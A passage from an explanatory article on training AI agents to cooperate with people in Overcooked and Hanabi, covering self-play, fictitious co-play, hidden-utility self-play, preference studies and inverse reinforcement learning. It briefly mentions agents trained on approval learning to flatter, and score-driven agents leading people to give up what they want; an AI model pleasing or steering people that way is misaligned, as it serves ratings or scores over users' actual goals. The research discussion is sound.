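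Neither fact holds when the players share a score. Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage can each step to their own left or right, and they get past each other if both choose the same side. Always stepping left and always stepping right are both perfect conventions. Self-play settles on one of them by chance, and the agent then gets past its own copies every time. Two agents from separate training runs collide about half the time, and more training can't help because each already has a perfect score. If a kitchen needs ten such conventions, separately trained agents agree on all ten in about one of a thousand pairings.

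In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a game where four agents start in the same cell of a small grid and score by reaching four different goals, which can be assigned to them in 24 ways. Self-play agents earned 990 points an episode with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. A convention can also be impossible for a person to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

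### The 2019 kitchen experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested how much this matters when the partner is a person. They built five kitchens, each of which makes coordination difficult in a different way. In Coordination Ring, the cooks move around a narrow loop and have to agree on a direction. In Counter Circuit, the fastest plan is to pass onions across the middle counter instead of carrying them around it. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

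For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and split the recordings in half. From each half they trained a human model by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning that predicts a person's next move from the current situation. One model served as a practice partner for agents. The other, the "proxy human", was not used in training and stood in for a real person in the tests. Both models were crude and sometimes walked into a partner over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model move at random.

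The main comparison was between an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a small population whose members practised with each other, and one trained mostly with the first human model. The score was the number of points a team earned in 400 time steps. Carroll and colleagues also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy human, to see how high a score was possible with that partner.

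The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners trained the same way. With the proxy human, they struggled to match the cloned model, which only imitates human play. The agent that had practised with a human model did far better and came closer to the gold standard, which was lower than what self-play agents earned with their copies because an imperfect partner limits what any team can achieve. So the proxy human's lack of skill explains part of the drop in the self-play and population agents' scores, and their wrong expectations about their partner explain the rest.

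Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people made up some of the difference by adapting. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

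A human model helps only if it is good enough. In two kitchens, the cloned model played badly, and the agent trained with it had a smaller advantage. A planning agent that relied on the first human model got stuck in loops when it was paired with the proxy human.

A cloned model is noisier than a self-play partner, so an agent that practises with it sees more varied situations. This variety, rather than the model's resemblance to people, may explain the results. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the population agents should have been more robust too and still failed, but they couldn't rule it out, and later work has made it more plausible.

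### A pool of practice partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play, the method that produced the onion agent. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished one. The different starting points led to different conventions, and the saved versions had different levels of skill. The researchers then froze all 96 versions and trained one new agent to earn the highest average score with them as partners. Since the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

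Including less skilled partners in training greatly improved the results. When paired with a cloned human model, the agent trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups an episode, against 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. With partners that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any rival agent, including one trained with a human model as in the 2019 experiment. Training with varied partners and no human data can therefore work better than training with an imprecise model of a person.

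None of this tests what happens when the partner wants something else, because the kitchens in both studies offered only one kind of soup. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known and fixed reward and does not make agents infer human preferences in general. They add that it may well produce poor partners if people approach the task differently than the reward implies.

In the tomato kitchen, for example, training on the score favours onions. A partner trained from a new starting point may take a different route to the onions, and an earlier version of a partner may carry them clumsily, but adding more partners of this kind only adds more onion cooks. An untrained partner may drop a tomato into a pot by accident, but it won't reliably add two more.

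As a result, the final agent hardly ever practises in a kitchen where a pot holds two tomatoes and its partner is bringing a third. The network still produces some action there, but training has not corrected it. Adding an onion lowers the agent's own score too, so practice with a tomato cook could correct the mistake without any change to the reward.

### Giving the practice partners hidden rewards

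Hidden-utility self-play adds such cooks to the pool. Yu and colleagues define a game with two reward functions. The task reward $R_t$ is the ordinary score, which the agent's policy $\pi_a$ maximises. The hidden reward $R_w$ belongs to the partner, whose policy $\pi_w$ maximises it, and only the partner can see it. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by their own reward while the other's policy stays the same:

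$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_w) \ge J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w' \mid R_w) \quad \text{for all } \pi_w',$$

$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \ge J(\pi_a', \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \quad \text{for all } \pi_a'.$$

The method first generates hidden rewards for the partners. The space of possible reward functions is far too large to search, so Yu and colleagues use a weighted sum of game events, $R_w = w \cdot \phi$. The vector $\phi$ records which events have just happened, and $w$ contains a weight for each. Distant Tomato has eleven weights, each drawn at random from a short list. For instance, taking an onion from the dispenser is worth −5, 0 or 5, and putting a tomato in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. The ordinary score has a weight of 0 or 1, so about half the partners get no reward for it. A partner may earn 10 points for adding an ingredient that makes a soup worthless.

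These lists allow 34,992 reward functions, of which Yu and colleagues drew 36. The lists also reflect some knowledge of the evaluation that followed. Taking a tomato from the dispenser is worth 0, 10 or 20, so about two thirds of the random partners have a direct incentive to fetch tomatoes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the domain has to choose the events. Designers can't deliberately add a preference to the pool if none of the events captures it, such as wanting the other cook to stay out of one's way.

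For each of the 36 rewards, Yu and colleagues trained a partner and an agent together until they reached an approximate equilibrium, then kept the partner. Many of these partners behaved alike, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. To filter them, the researchers counted how often each event occurred in each partner's games, divided each count by the highest count for that event, and added up the differences between partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one partner takes 30 tomatoes and no onions, a second takes 28 tomatoes and one onion, and a third takes 30 onions and no tomatoes. The first two differ by 0.1, and the first and third differ by 2. Starting from the first partner, the procedure would add the third next because it differs more. It continues until it has 18 partners.

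The other 18 partners in the pool are trained on the score with maximum-entropy population training, an existing method that gives a population of agents a bonus for behaving unpredictably as a group. These partners keep the agent good at ordinary play. When all 36 partners in the pool were random, the score with a human model in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to between 94 and 100, depending on which cook the agent controlled.

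The case for filtering is less clear. The score in Coordination Ring fell from 160 to 139 when the training pool combined the score-trained half with all 36 random partners, and Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to duplicates. But an agent trained with only the 36 unfiltered partners, which included the same duplicates, scored about 158.

In the last stage, a new agent practises with partners drawn at random from the pool. It has a memory of the current game, so it can pick up what its partner is doing. Its objective is

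$$\pi_A = \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{R_w}\big[J(\pi', \tilde\pi_w(R_w) \mid R_t)\big],$$

where $\tilde\pi_w(R_w)$ is the partner that the hidden reward $R_w$ produced. The hidden reward determines who the partner is, while the agent's return depends on $R_t$ alone.

In Distant Tomato, the final agent also trained with bonuses. It received 10 points for taking a tomato when a partly filled pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't already carrying one, and 5 for placing a tomato in a way that kept the pot's best possible reward intact. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The bonuses shrank to half their original size during training, whereas in the other kitchens they shrank to zero. They encouraged the agent to help finish a tomato soup that its partner had started and discouraged it from starting one itself. The rival agents seem to have trained with the same bonuses,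 but partners who never start a tomato soup offer few chances to earn them.

### What the lemma establishes

The lemma of Yu and colleagues, that any fixed policy $\pi$ is the partner's half of an equilibrium for some hidden reward, follows quickly from the definition above. Let the hidden reward be constant, say 5 points at every step. Every policy then earns the partner the same return, so the first inequality holds for $\pi$. Choose $\pi_a^*$ to be a best response to $\pi$ under the game's score, so that the second inequality also holds. The same constant reward, which describes a partner who doesn't care what happens, therefore fits a tomato cook, an onion cook and a cook who walks in circles.

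The proof in the paper's appendix avoids this shortcut by adding a bonus for entropy, or randomness, to each player's reward. A partner with a constant reward would then choose among the six moves at random. But a different reward does the job almost as easily. If $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, let

$$R_w(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the partner follows a policy $d$, the expected reward at each step, including the bonus, is $-\alpha$ times the KL divergence of $d$ from $\pi$, which reaches its maximum of zero when $d$ equals $\pi$. The recipe needs a policy that gives every move some probability. It rewards the partner for doing what it usually does, so the same reward would fit a cook who likes tomatoes and one who fetches them out of habit or because of a misjudged distance. Yu and colleagues' own construction also allows an arbitrary number for each state, so infinitely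 many hidden rewards produce the same behaviour.

The lemma therefore shows that hidden rewards can produce any fixed way of playing, which is all the training method requires. It doesn't show that anyone could recover a person's preferences from their behaviour. It also doesn't cover people who change their approach after a few collisions, because its policies depend only on the current state.

According to a second theorem, for any distance $\epsilon$, some distribution over hidden rewards would train an agent whose score with real people is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The proof covers the space of policies with a fine grid and assigns a separate reward to every point. With six moves, rewards of at most 20 and a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a score within one soup of the best requires dividing each probability into 240,000 steps. The proof also weights the rewards by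 how common each policy is among people, which nobody knows. It therefore doesn't show how well 18 partners cover the people an agent will meet.

### Results with models, scripts and people

Yu and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained by fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy population training and trajectory diversity, which rewards practice partners for producing different sequences of play. They trained each of the four agents with a pool of 36 partners.

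Hidden rewards made little difference when agents were paired with the 2019 human models. Hidden-utility self-play scored 300 and 217 in the two positions of Asymmetric Advantages, where the best rivals scored 292 and 204. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it matched maximum-entropy training or trailed it by a few points. Careful training made a much bigger difference. Yu and colleagues' version of fictitious co-play scored 283 in the first position of Asymmetric Advantages, twice the best previously published result. A large gain from hidden rewards was unlikely in these tests because the kitchens contain only onions and the human models reproduce only a narrow part of what people do.

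The gain came with scripted partners, which follow simple hand-written rules. One of them puts tomatoes in pots whenever it can and otherwise wanders about. In Distant Tomato, the new agent earned 277.9 points with this partner, or about 14 soups, while the rival agents managed roughly one soup. In individual games on Yu and colleagues' project page, the rivals score 0, 0 and 20 with this partner and the new agent scores 300. The script was not in the training pool, and its behaviour differed measurably from that of the partners in the pool. But the pool did contain other partners rewarded for fetching tomatoes, so the result shows that the agent can generalise from some tomato cooks to another. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could adapt to a preference the designers hadn't thought of.

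The advantage also shrank when the partner was a script that spent half its time on tomatoes and half on deliveries. The new agent earned 235 points with this partner, and the other agents earned between 165 and 180. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and a wider choice of soups, the new agent did no better than fictitious co-play when paired with the same kind of script.

Sixty volunteers then played, twelve in each kitchen. They first tried the agents freely and ranked them, mostly preferring the new one. The researchers then told them to score as many points as possible over 24 games. The researchers also slowed the agents down, because people in earlier trials had felt that their own contribution was small when they played with a fast partner. The results for Distant Tomato are below, with the scripted partner for comparison. A "wrong" placement spoils a pot that already holds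 tomatoes, and a "correct" one adds another tomato.

| | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with scripted tomato partner | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Wrong placements with people | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Correct placements with people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score with people, first position | 351.3 | 341.9 | 327.1 | 331.6 |
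| Score with people, second position | 320.5 | 313.9 | 316.0 | 305.9 |

The rivals never added a tomato to a pot of tomatoes. The new agent did so regularly and made about half as many wrong placements, though the training bonuses may be part of the reason. It still didn't get the highest score with people in this kitchen. Scores varied by about 60 to 80 points around these averages, so the ranking means little, but there is no sign that helping with tomatoes raised the score. That isn't surprising, since the volunteers were trying to score and cooking onions is how to score here.

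Scores with human partners improved most clearly in kitchens where the agent's flexibility mattered more than its partner's preferences. In Many Orders, teams with the new agent earned 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for teams with the other agents. The new agent picked up an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot, while the others picked up between 1.3 and 2.0. In Counter Circuit, it passed more onions across the counter and scored about 20 points more than the best of the other agents. Training with partners who have unusual objectives seems to make an agent a better teammate even for people who only want points.

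### What the trained agent still maximises

The agent cooks tomatoes with the scripted partner because that is the best way to score with that partner. It never receives the partner's hidden reward, in training or afterwards. The method makes the agent more competent, so it no longer ruins soups because it has never seen a partner who cooks tomatoes. This helps the person when the same next move serves both their plan and the score, but nothing in the objective favours the person when the two conflict.

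How often they conflict depends on how partners react. In the invented kitchen from earlier, a team can earn 200 points from onion soup or 160 from tomato soup. Suppose that every partner prefers tomatoes, but some insist on them and spoil any onion soup, while the rest accept onion soup if they find onions in the pot. An agent that has to choose one plan for all of them earns more points on average with tomatoes if more than a fifth of the partners insist, and every partner then gets the soup they prefer.

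If the agent has a memory, it can start an onion soup, watch what the partner does, and switch to tomatoes only if the partner insists. It earns nearly 200 points with people who give way and nearly 160 with those who don't. Memory helps the agent read its partner and raises its score, but the people who give way lose the tomato soup that an agent without memory would have made for them. Yu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether their agent does this, because the scripted tomato partner never gives way and the volunteers had instructions to pursue the score.

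Replacing $R_t$ with $R_w$ in the final stage would give the agent whatever reward its partner receives. This is easy in simulation, where the designer knows every partner's hidden reward, but with a real person the agent would have to infer the reward from the person's behavior. The change would also remove the designer's objective. Some of the random partners are rewarded for ruining soups, and an agent trained to serve them would learn to help them do it.

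### Newer ways of preparing for strangers

Research since 2025 has mostly used other methods to make agents more robust to unfamiliar partners, and has rarely tested them with partners who have different aims. Jha and colleagues (2025), for example, trained a single agent by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and found that it could cooperate with people it had never met. Because the floor plan kept changing during training, conventions that relied on one layout were of little use to the agent.

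Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a few partners by self-play across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with all these versions, again in changing kitchens. The agent's network also has to predict the next state of the game, which encourages it to track the partner because that state depends partly on what the partner does. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens it had not trained in, and they scored highest with this agent.

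The agent mainly tracks its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues could infer a partner's stage of training from the agent's internal network activity, with more accuracy as the game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently because such a partner was likely to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to use the onion to complete a different pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. This adaptation is useful, but every partner in the pool had learned from the same shared score. The tests paired the agent with other agents trained on that score, with cloned human models and with real people, but none deliberately gave the partner a different aim.

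Training in varied kitchens might still help an agent work with a partner who prefers tomato soup. If some of the generated kitchens had tomatoes nearby and onions far away, partners trained to maximize the score would cook tomatoes there, and the agent would learn to finish a tomato soup without meeting anyone who prefers it. But it would have no reason to cook tomatoes for someone who likes them in a kitchen where onions are quicker. Zhang and colleagues varied the positions of onions, pots and serving areas, so their results don't show whether either prediction is right.

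The method of Kang and colleagues, state-blocked coordination, is closer to hidden rewards. A practice partner loses points for entering certain states of the game, or in practice for coming near them:

$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \, \mathbb{1}[\text{next state is blocked}].$$

Different sets of blocked states force the partners to find different ways of doing the task. The final agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself. It trains on the plain score and is not told which states are blocked. In the game with four goals, it earned 957 points when paired with agents from other training runs, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play and 77 for self-play.

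These partners have a different objective from the agent. A cook who loses points for approaching the onion dispenser behaves much like someone who dislikes onions. But the method deliberately makes the strongest conflicts rare. It estimates how much value the team loses when a state is blocked, written $\Delta V$, and picks that state with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$, where $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a state whose blocking loses the team 2 points is only about 14 per cent as likely to be picked as one whose blocking loses nothing. This protects the agent from useless partners, but it also removes people whose wishes would greatly lower the score. The main tests with artificial partners paired agents from separate runs of the same method, which have different conventions but the same objective.

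In-context adaptation lets an agent adjust to its partner during play without changing the network's weights. Yu and colleagues' final agent does this within a single game. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to choose moves based on the history of recent play with the same partner. Such an agent could in principle notice in the first game that its partner wants tomatoes and fetch them from the start of the second. The human study didn't test for that, since its participants were pursuing the score.

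Mutual adaptation, where both sides adjust, is harder to train for. Real people learn, but fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play both freeze their practice partners before the final stage, and the 2019 human model didn't learn either. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one path to the serving area even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else. Practice with partners who learn might prepare an agent for this and reduce collisions. But if the agent's reward is still the score, training will also reward the agent when a tomato cook learns to stop fetching tomatoes.

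## Team score and what people want from an AI partner

When a player who wants to cook tomatoes gives up and fetches onions, the team's score rises, so a researcher who looks only at scores will count the game as a success. Asking people which partner they want, or letting them choose one, can show what the score leaves out. The partners people prefer are sometimes, but not always, the ones they score highest with, and how to interpret these preferences depends heavily on the goal the researchers gave them.

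### Ranking partners in free play

More than 90 per cent of the volunteers in Yu and colleagues' hidden-utility study were new to Overcooked. Before the scored games, they played freely with the four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked them by how much each had helped. Yu and colleagues treat this feedback as their fundamental measure, because a person with unusual preferences may score badly even with a good partner.

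For each pair of agents, the researchers took the share of people who ranked one above the other and subtracted the share who ranked them the other way round. People ranked the agent trained with hidden rewards clearly ahead in four of the five kitchens, but in Coordination Ring they ranked the maximum-entropy agent above it. With twelve people in each kitchen, a seven-to-five split gives a margin of 17 percentage points, so only large margins are good evidence of a preference.

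In Distant Tomato, participants commonly agreed that the hidden-utility agent was the best partner. When they later played for points, they scored no better with it than with the other agents, so score doesn't explain their preference. The reason is unclear because the study doesn't report what each person was trying to do during free play. The agent may have helped tomato cooks get their soup, or it may just have annoyed people less.

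### When ratings and scores agree

In other kitchen studies, people prefer the partner they score more with. Kang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people play 60-second games with their state-blocking agent and several rivals, without telling them which was which. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants gave it the highest ratings for smooth collaboration on a 1-to-7 scale.

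McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) found the same pattern in the first experiment of *Controllable Complementarity*. Fifty-nine people played 45-second rounds with a self-play agent and with an agent trained on varied rewards, and after each pair of rounds they said which partner they preferred. In four of the five kitchens, the agent trained on varied rewards delivered more soups and most people preferred it. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it didn't deliver more soups and most people didn't prefer it.

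This agreement is unsurprising because an agent that blocks a narrow passage lowers the team's score and irritates the person, so fixing the fault improves both measures. These kitchens also offered only onion soup, so people had little chance to want a result the score didn't reward.

### Equal scores and unequal ratings in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. The team builds five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method designed for cooperating with strangers. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play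 and score higher with it than with SmartBot.

Team scores did not differ significantly between the agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. A sample of 29 is too small to show that the agents are equally good, but the result does show that people can strongly prefer one agent even when any difference in score is too small to detect. People's ratings of how well the team was playing rose slightly with the score (a correlation of about 0.28), while their ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly related to it.

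Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 people and eight agents, one of which moved at random. The final score again predicted preferences only weakly. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good or plainly bad moves, such as discarding a card that the agent had enough information to identify as playable.

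People in these games wanted the same result as the agent, since more points were better for both. They seem to have wanted a partner whose moves made sense to them, and SmartBot's use of common human conventions probably helped. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tries to measure such impressions more carefully, drawing on three studies with 409 participants to develop questionnaires about perceived cooperation. In one of the studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. Ratings of the human partner provide a baseline that a comparison between two agents lacks.

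### Giving people control over the partner

The second experiment of McDonald and Gonzalez let people change what the agent was trying to do. During training, the agent's reward was the shared score $R$ plus three private bonuses:

$$r' = R + \omega_1 \psi_1 + \omega_2 \psi_2 + \omega_3 \psi_3.$$

The terms $\psi_1$, $\psi_2$ and $\psi_3$ record whether the agent has just delivered a soup, put an onion in a pot or put soup in a dish. The weights $\omega$ changed at random between training games, and the agent could see them, so it learned a different way of playing for each combination. A delivery is worth 1 point to the team. With $\omega_1$ at −1, the agent gains nothing by delivering a soup itself but still gains a point when the person does, so it has reason to leave deliveries to the person.

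In the experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this agent. They could set the first to "encourage", "discourage" or "neutral" for two jobs, handling onions and delivering dishes. The second had random settings that they could see but not change, and the third had random, hidden settings. Participants earned a bonus for every dish. After three rounds with each version, they chose a partner for a final round. The researchers' model predicts that in every kitchen, most people would choose the version they could control.

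The ratings, on a 21-step scale, show the same pattern. With the score held constant, people rated the controllable partner 1.39 steps more enjoyable and 1.55 steps more effective than the one with hidden settings. Each extra point of score added 1.23 steps of enjoyment. If a point there means a dish, as it does in the first experiment, control added slightly more enjoyment than another dish did. People rated the controllable partner 0.83 steps more enjoyable than the one whose settings they could see but not change.

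Some of this effect may come from people getting settings they like rather than from having control. The analysis adjusts for the settings but not for whether each person liked them. Researchers could separate the two by giving people the settings they had chosen earlier without letting them choose again.

In three of the five kitchens, the settings people chose for the final round tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner more than some extra dishes. But people might also have wanted a job to themselves, or not have known which settings scored best after a few short rounds. The first two explanations are preferences and the third is a mistake, and we can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

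Unlike the agent trained with hidden rewards, this one pursues a reward that includes the person's settings, so it can accept a lower score to do what the person asked. But the designers chose which settings are available, so someone can ask this agent to stay away from the onions but not to help make tomato soup.

### Partners with interests of their own

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied a game in which the agent's reward can conflict with the person's. In Coins, two players of different colours collect coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best overall if they collect only coins of their own colour.

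The researchers trained two agents to maximise only their own reward and two to balance their own reward with the other player's. They made one agent of each kind clumsy by overriding half of its chosen moves. In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute games with these agents and earned 10 cents a point. They rated each agent's competence and its warmth, including how well-intentioned it seemed. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred.

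People's own scores accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in their preferences, and their ratings of their AI partners' warmth and competence accounted for about 44 per cent. The ratings also explained preferences better than scores did in a second study, in which 99 people played with 2 points added to every outcome so that nobody could lose points.

In the third study, 301 people each played one game with a single agent, then chose whether to play another with it or alone. They were still earning money, so the choice could reduce their earnings. The score accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in these choices and the ratings for about 24 per cent. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while perceived competence made no clear difference.

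In the first two studies, people preferred less competent partners once warmth was taken into account. They liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the efficient selfish one. This makes sense under the original rules, because a selfish partner that misses coins does less damage. It's less obvious why the preference persisted when a partner could no longer take points away, although an efficient partner still left fewer coins to collect.

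People may call a partner warm because they enjoyed the game, so the warmth ratings could partly restate their preference for that partner. But when the researchers trained the agents differently, both the warmth ratings and the preferences changed, so enjoyment can't be the whole explanation. People seem to notice whether a partner's objective takes theirs into account, and to care about this beyond its effect on their own points.

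### What the instructions do to the evidence

Telling participants to score as many points as possible gives them the designer's objective. A participant who likes tomato soup should then ignore that preference, and an agent that also ignores it will look like a good partner. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent can handle a user whose preferences differ from the designer's objective. Payment can have the same effect. McDonald and Gonzalez paid people for each dish, and the 2021 Hanabi study offered an extra $50 to the highest scorer.

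Yu and colleagues point out that people told to score may adapt to the agent, but some of their volunteers seem to have kept cooking tomatoes. In the Distant Tomato games where the person preferred onions, the hidden-utility agent averaged 340 points and fictitious co-play averaged 344. Across all games, the averages were 319 and 336. The hidden-utility agent may have fallen further behind because it helped tomato cooks make the slower soup, in which case its lower score is a sign that it served them better. But the trajectory-diversity agent also averaged 13 points less across all games, even though it never added a tomato to a pot of tomatoes, so chance could explain much of the difference.

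Instructing people to pursue a particular goal can be reasonable, since a common goal makes it easier to compare how well teams did, and an agent should be able to help people who do want points. Paying people also doesn't necessarily align their goals with the agent's. In Coins, the researchers paid people for their own points, which the selfish agents had no reason to protect. The problem arises when researchers instruct people to pursue exactly the reward that the agent trained on.

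### Satisfaction is also a proxy

A person's rating of an agent is also only a proxy for what the person wants, so judging agents on ratings instead of scores could reward a partner for being agreeable even if it didn't help much. In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, people called the controllable partner more effective even when it hadn't produced more dishes. It may have been more effective at what they cared about, or having control may have made them more generous.

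Yu and colleagues slowed their agents down so that people had more to do, which shows how a partner could become more satisfying but less helpful. A slower partner is an improvement for someone playing for fun, since taking part is much of what they want. Someone who needs forty meals by noon might find it pleasant too, but would get less help.

McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents on people's preferences, but warn about Goodhart's law. Because of that risk, ratings are more trustworthy for testing an agent than for training it. None of the agents above were trained on the ratings people later gave them, so their high ratings were not a result of training to get high ratings. An agent trained on ratings would be rewarded for whatever pleases people, whether or not it helps them, just as chat models trained on approval can learn to flatter. The 2025 Hanabi study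 proposes shaping rewards from the measures that predict preferences, which would add a second proxy between the agent's reward and what the person wants.

A person's choice of partner is somewhat better evidence than their rating of one, because they can lose time or money by choosing badly. But the choice still doesn't show that the partner helped. People may stay with a pleasant partner because they never find out how much more they could have done with another.

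### Testing an agent against a private goal

A better experiment would record what each person wants before they meet the agent, then measure how much of it they get. In the tomato kitchen, each participant could draw a card that the agent can't see. One card would reward every soup, another only tomato soup, and a third soups served without the two cooks colliding. Because the researchers would assign the goals at random, they would know what each person was trying to do and could compare the same agent across goals. A Minecraft study of assistants that can't see the person's building goal uses a similar setup.

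People may not care much about assigned goals beyond the payment. A second group could choose a goal from a list or write their own before the game. These goals would be more genuine but harder to score, and people might leave out things they care about. Comparing the two groups would show whether an agent that serves assigned goals also serves the goals people choose themselves.

The results need two reference points: how much of the goal the person achieves when the agent stands out of the way, and how much they achieve when the agent knows the goal. If $G$ is success at the person's own goal, the agent's service is

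$$S = \frac{G_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{alone}}}{G_{\text{told}} - G_{\text{alone}}}.$$

In an invented example, a person paid to make tomato soup makes three soups alone and eight with an agent that knows the goal. Agent A cooks onions whenever it can, and the team serves four tomato soups and five onion soups. Agent B helps with the tomatoes, and the team serves seven tomato soups. A's team scores higher in the game, with 180 points to 140, but A's service is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for B. The service measure also accounts for a person who gives in and makes onion soup, because the researchers recorded the person's goal before the agent could influence it.

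Participants would still rate each partner and choose one for another game, preferably before learning how much they had earned. The experiment could also include a third agent that always steps aside but does no cooking. If people rate this agent as highly as B, the worry about agreeable partners is justified. If ratings rise and fall with $S$ even when the game's score stays the same, researchers would have good reason to use ratings where nobody can write down the person's goal.

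## Inferring what a person wants from behaviour and from the stated reward

In an experiment, a researcher can assign people a goal and record it before the game. An assistant in ordinary use can only infer the goal from what the person does and the reward the designer wrote. Both can mislead, because people make mistakes and designers write rewards with particular situations in mind.

### Working backwards from behaviour

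Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Behaviour cloning, which produced the human models in the 2019 kitchen experiment, only predicts the person's next move. An assistant that has correctly inferred the reward can also help in a kitchen with a different layout, do a job the person isn't doing, or do the person's own job better.

An IRL algorithm needs a human model to connect the reward with the behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people always act optimally. The usual alternative is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones:

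$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return, by the person's own reward, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how rational the person is (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*). A person with $\beta = 0$ acts at random, and their behaviour approaches optimal as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Suppose a cook is choosing between an onion and a tomato, and the onion is worth 2 points more to the cook. With $\beta$ at 1.1 the cook takes the tomato about 10 per cent of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.2 about 40 per cent.

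Now suppose an assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that its partner wants tomatoes and 0.8 that the partner wants the score. A tomato-lover picks up a tomato with probability 0.9, and a practised score-seeker does so with probability 0.1. If the partner picks up a tomato, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wants tomatoes} \mid \text{tomato}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

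If the assistant instead assumes that score-seekers are novices who pick up a tomato with probability 0.4, the same tomato raises the probability only to 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for longer runs of tomatoes and for a third human model.

| Tomatoes in a row | Score-seekers take one 10% of the time | 40% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
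| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The last column describes people who want points but wrongly believe that fetching tomatoes is the faster way to get them. They behave exactly like tomato-lovers, so the assistant can't tell the two groups apart from their behaviour, however many tomatoes they fetch.

If the assistant misjudges how noisy people are, more data tends to correct its inference. Suppose the partner is a novice score-seeker who takes four tomatoes and six onions, while the assistant assumes the 10 per cent model. The onions outweigh the tomatoes, and the probability that the partner wants tomatoes falls to 0.003. But more data makes the inference worse when the assistant fails to account for a systematic mistake. If the partner has misjudged the walk and the assistant uses the same model, five tomatoes make the assistant practically certain of a preference the partner doesn't have.

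### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Even a perfect human model leaves many rewards possible. In one of the first papers on IRL, in 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Kleine Büning and colleagues adapt their condition to a person who works alongside an agent. A reward $r$ fits the person's policy $\pi_H$, given the agent's policy $\pi_A$, if and only if

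$$\left(P_{\pi_A,\pi_H} - P_{\pi_A,b}\right)\left(I - \gamma P_{\pi_A,\pi_H}\right)^{-1} r \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every move } b.$$

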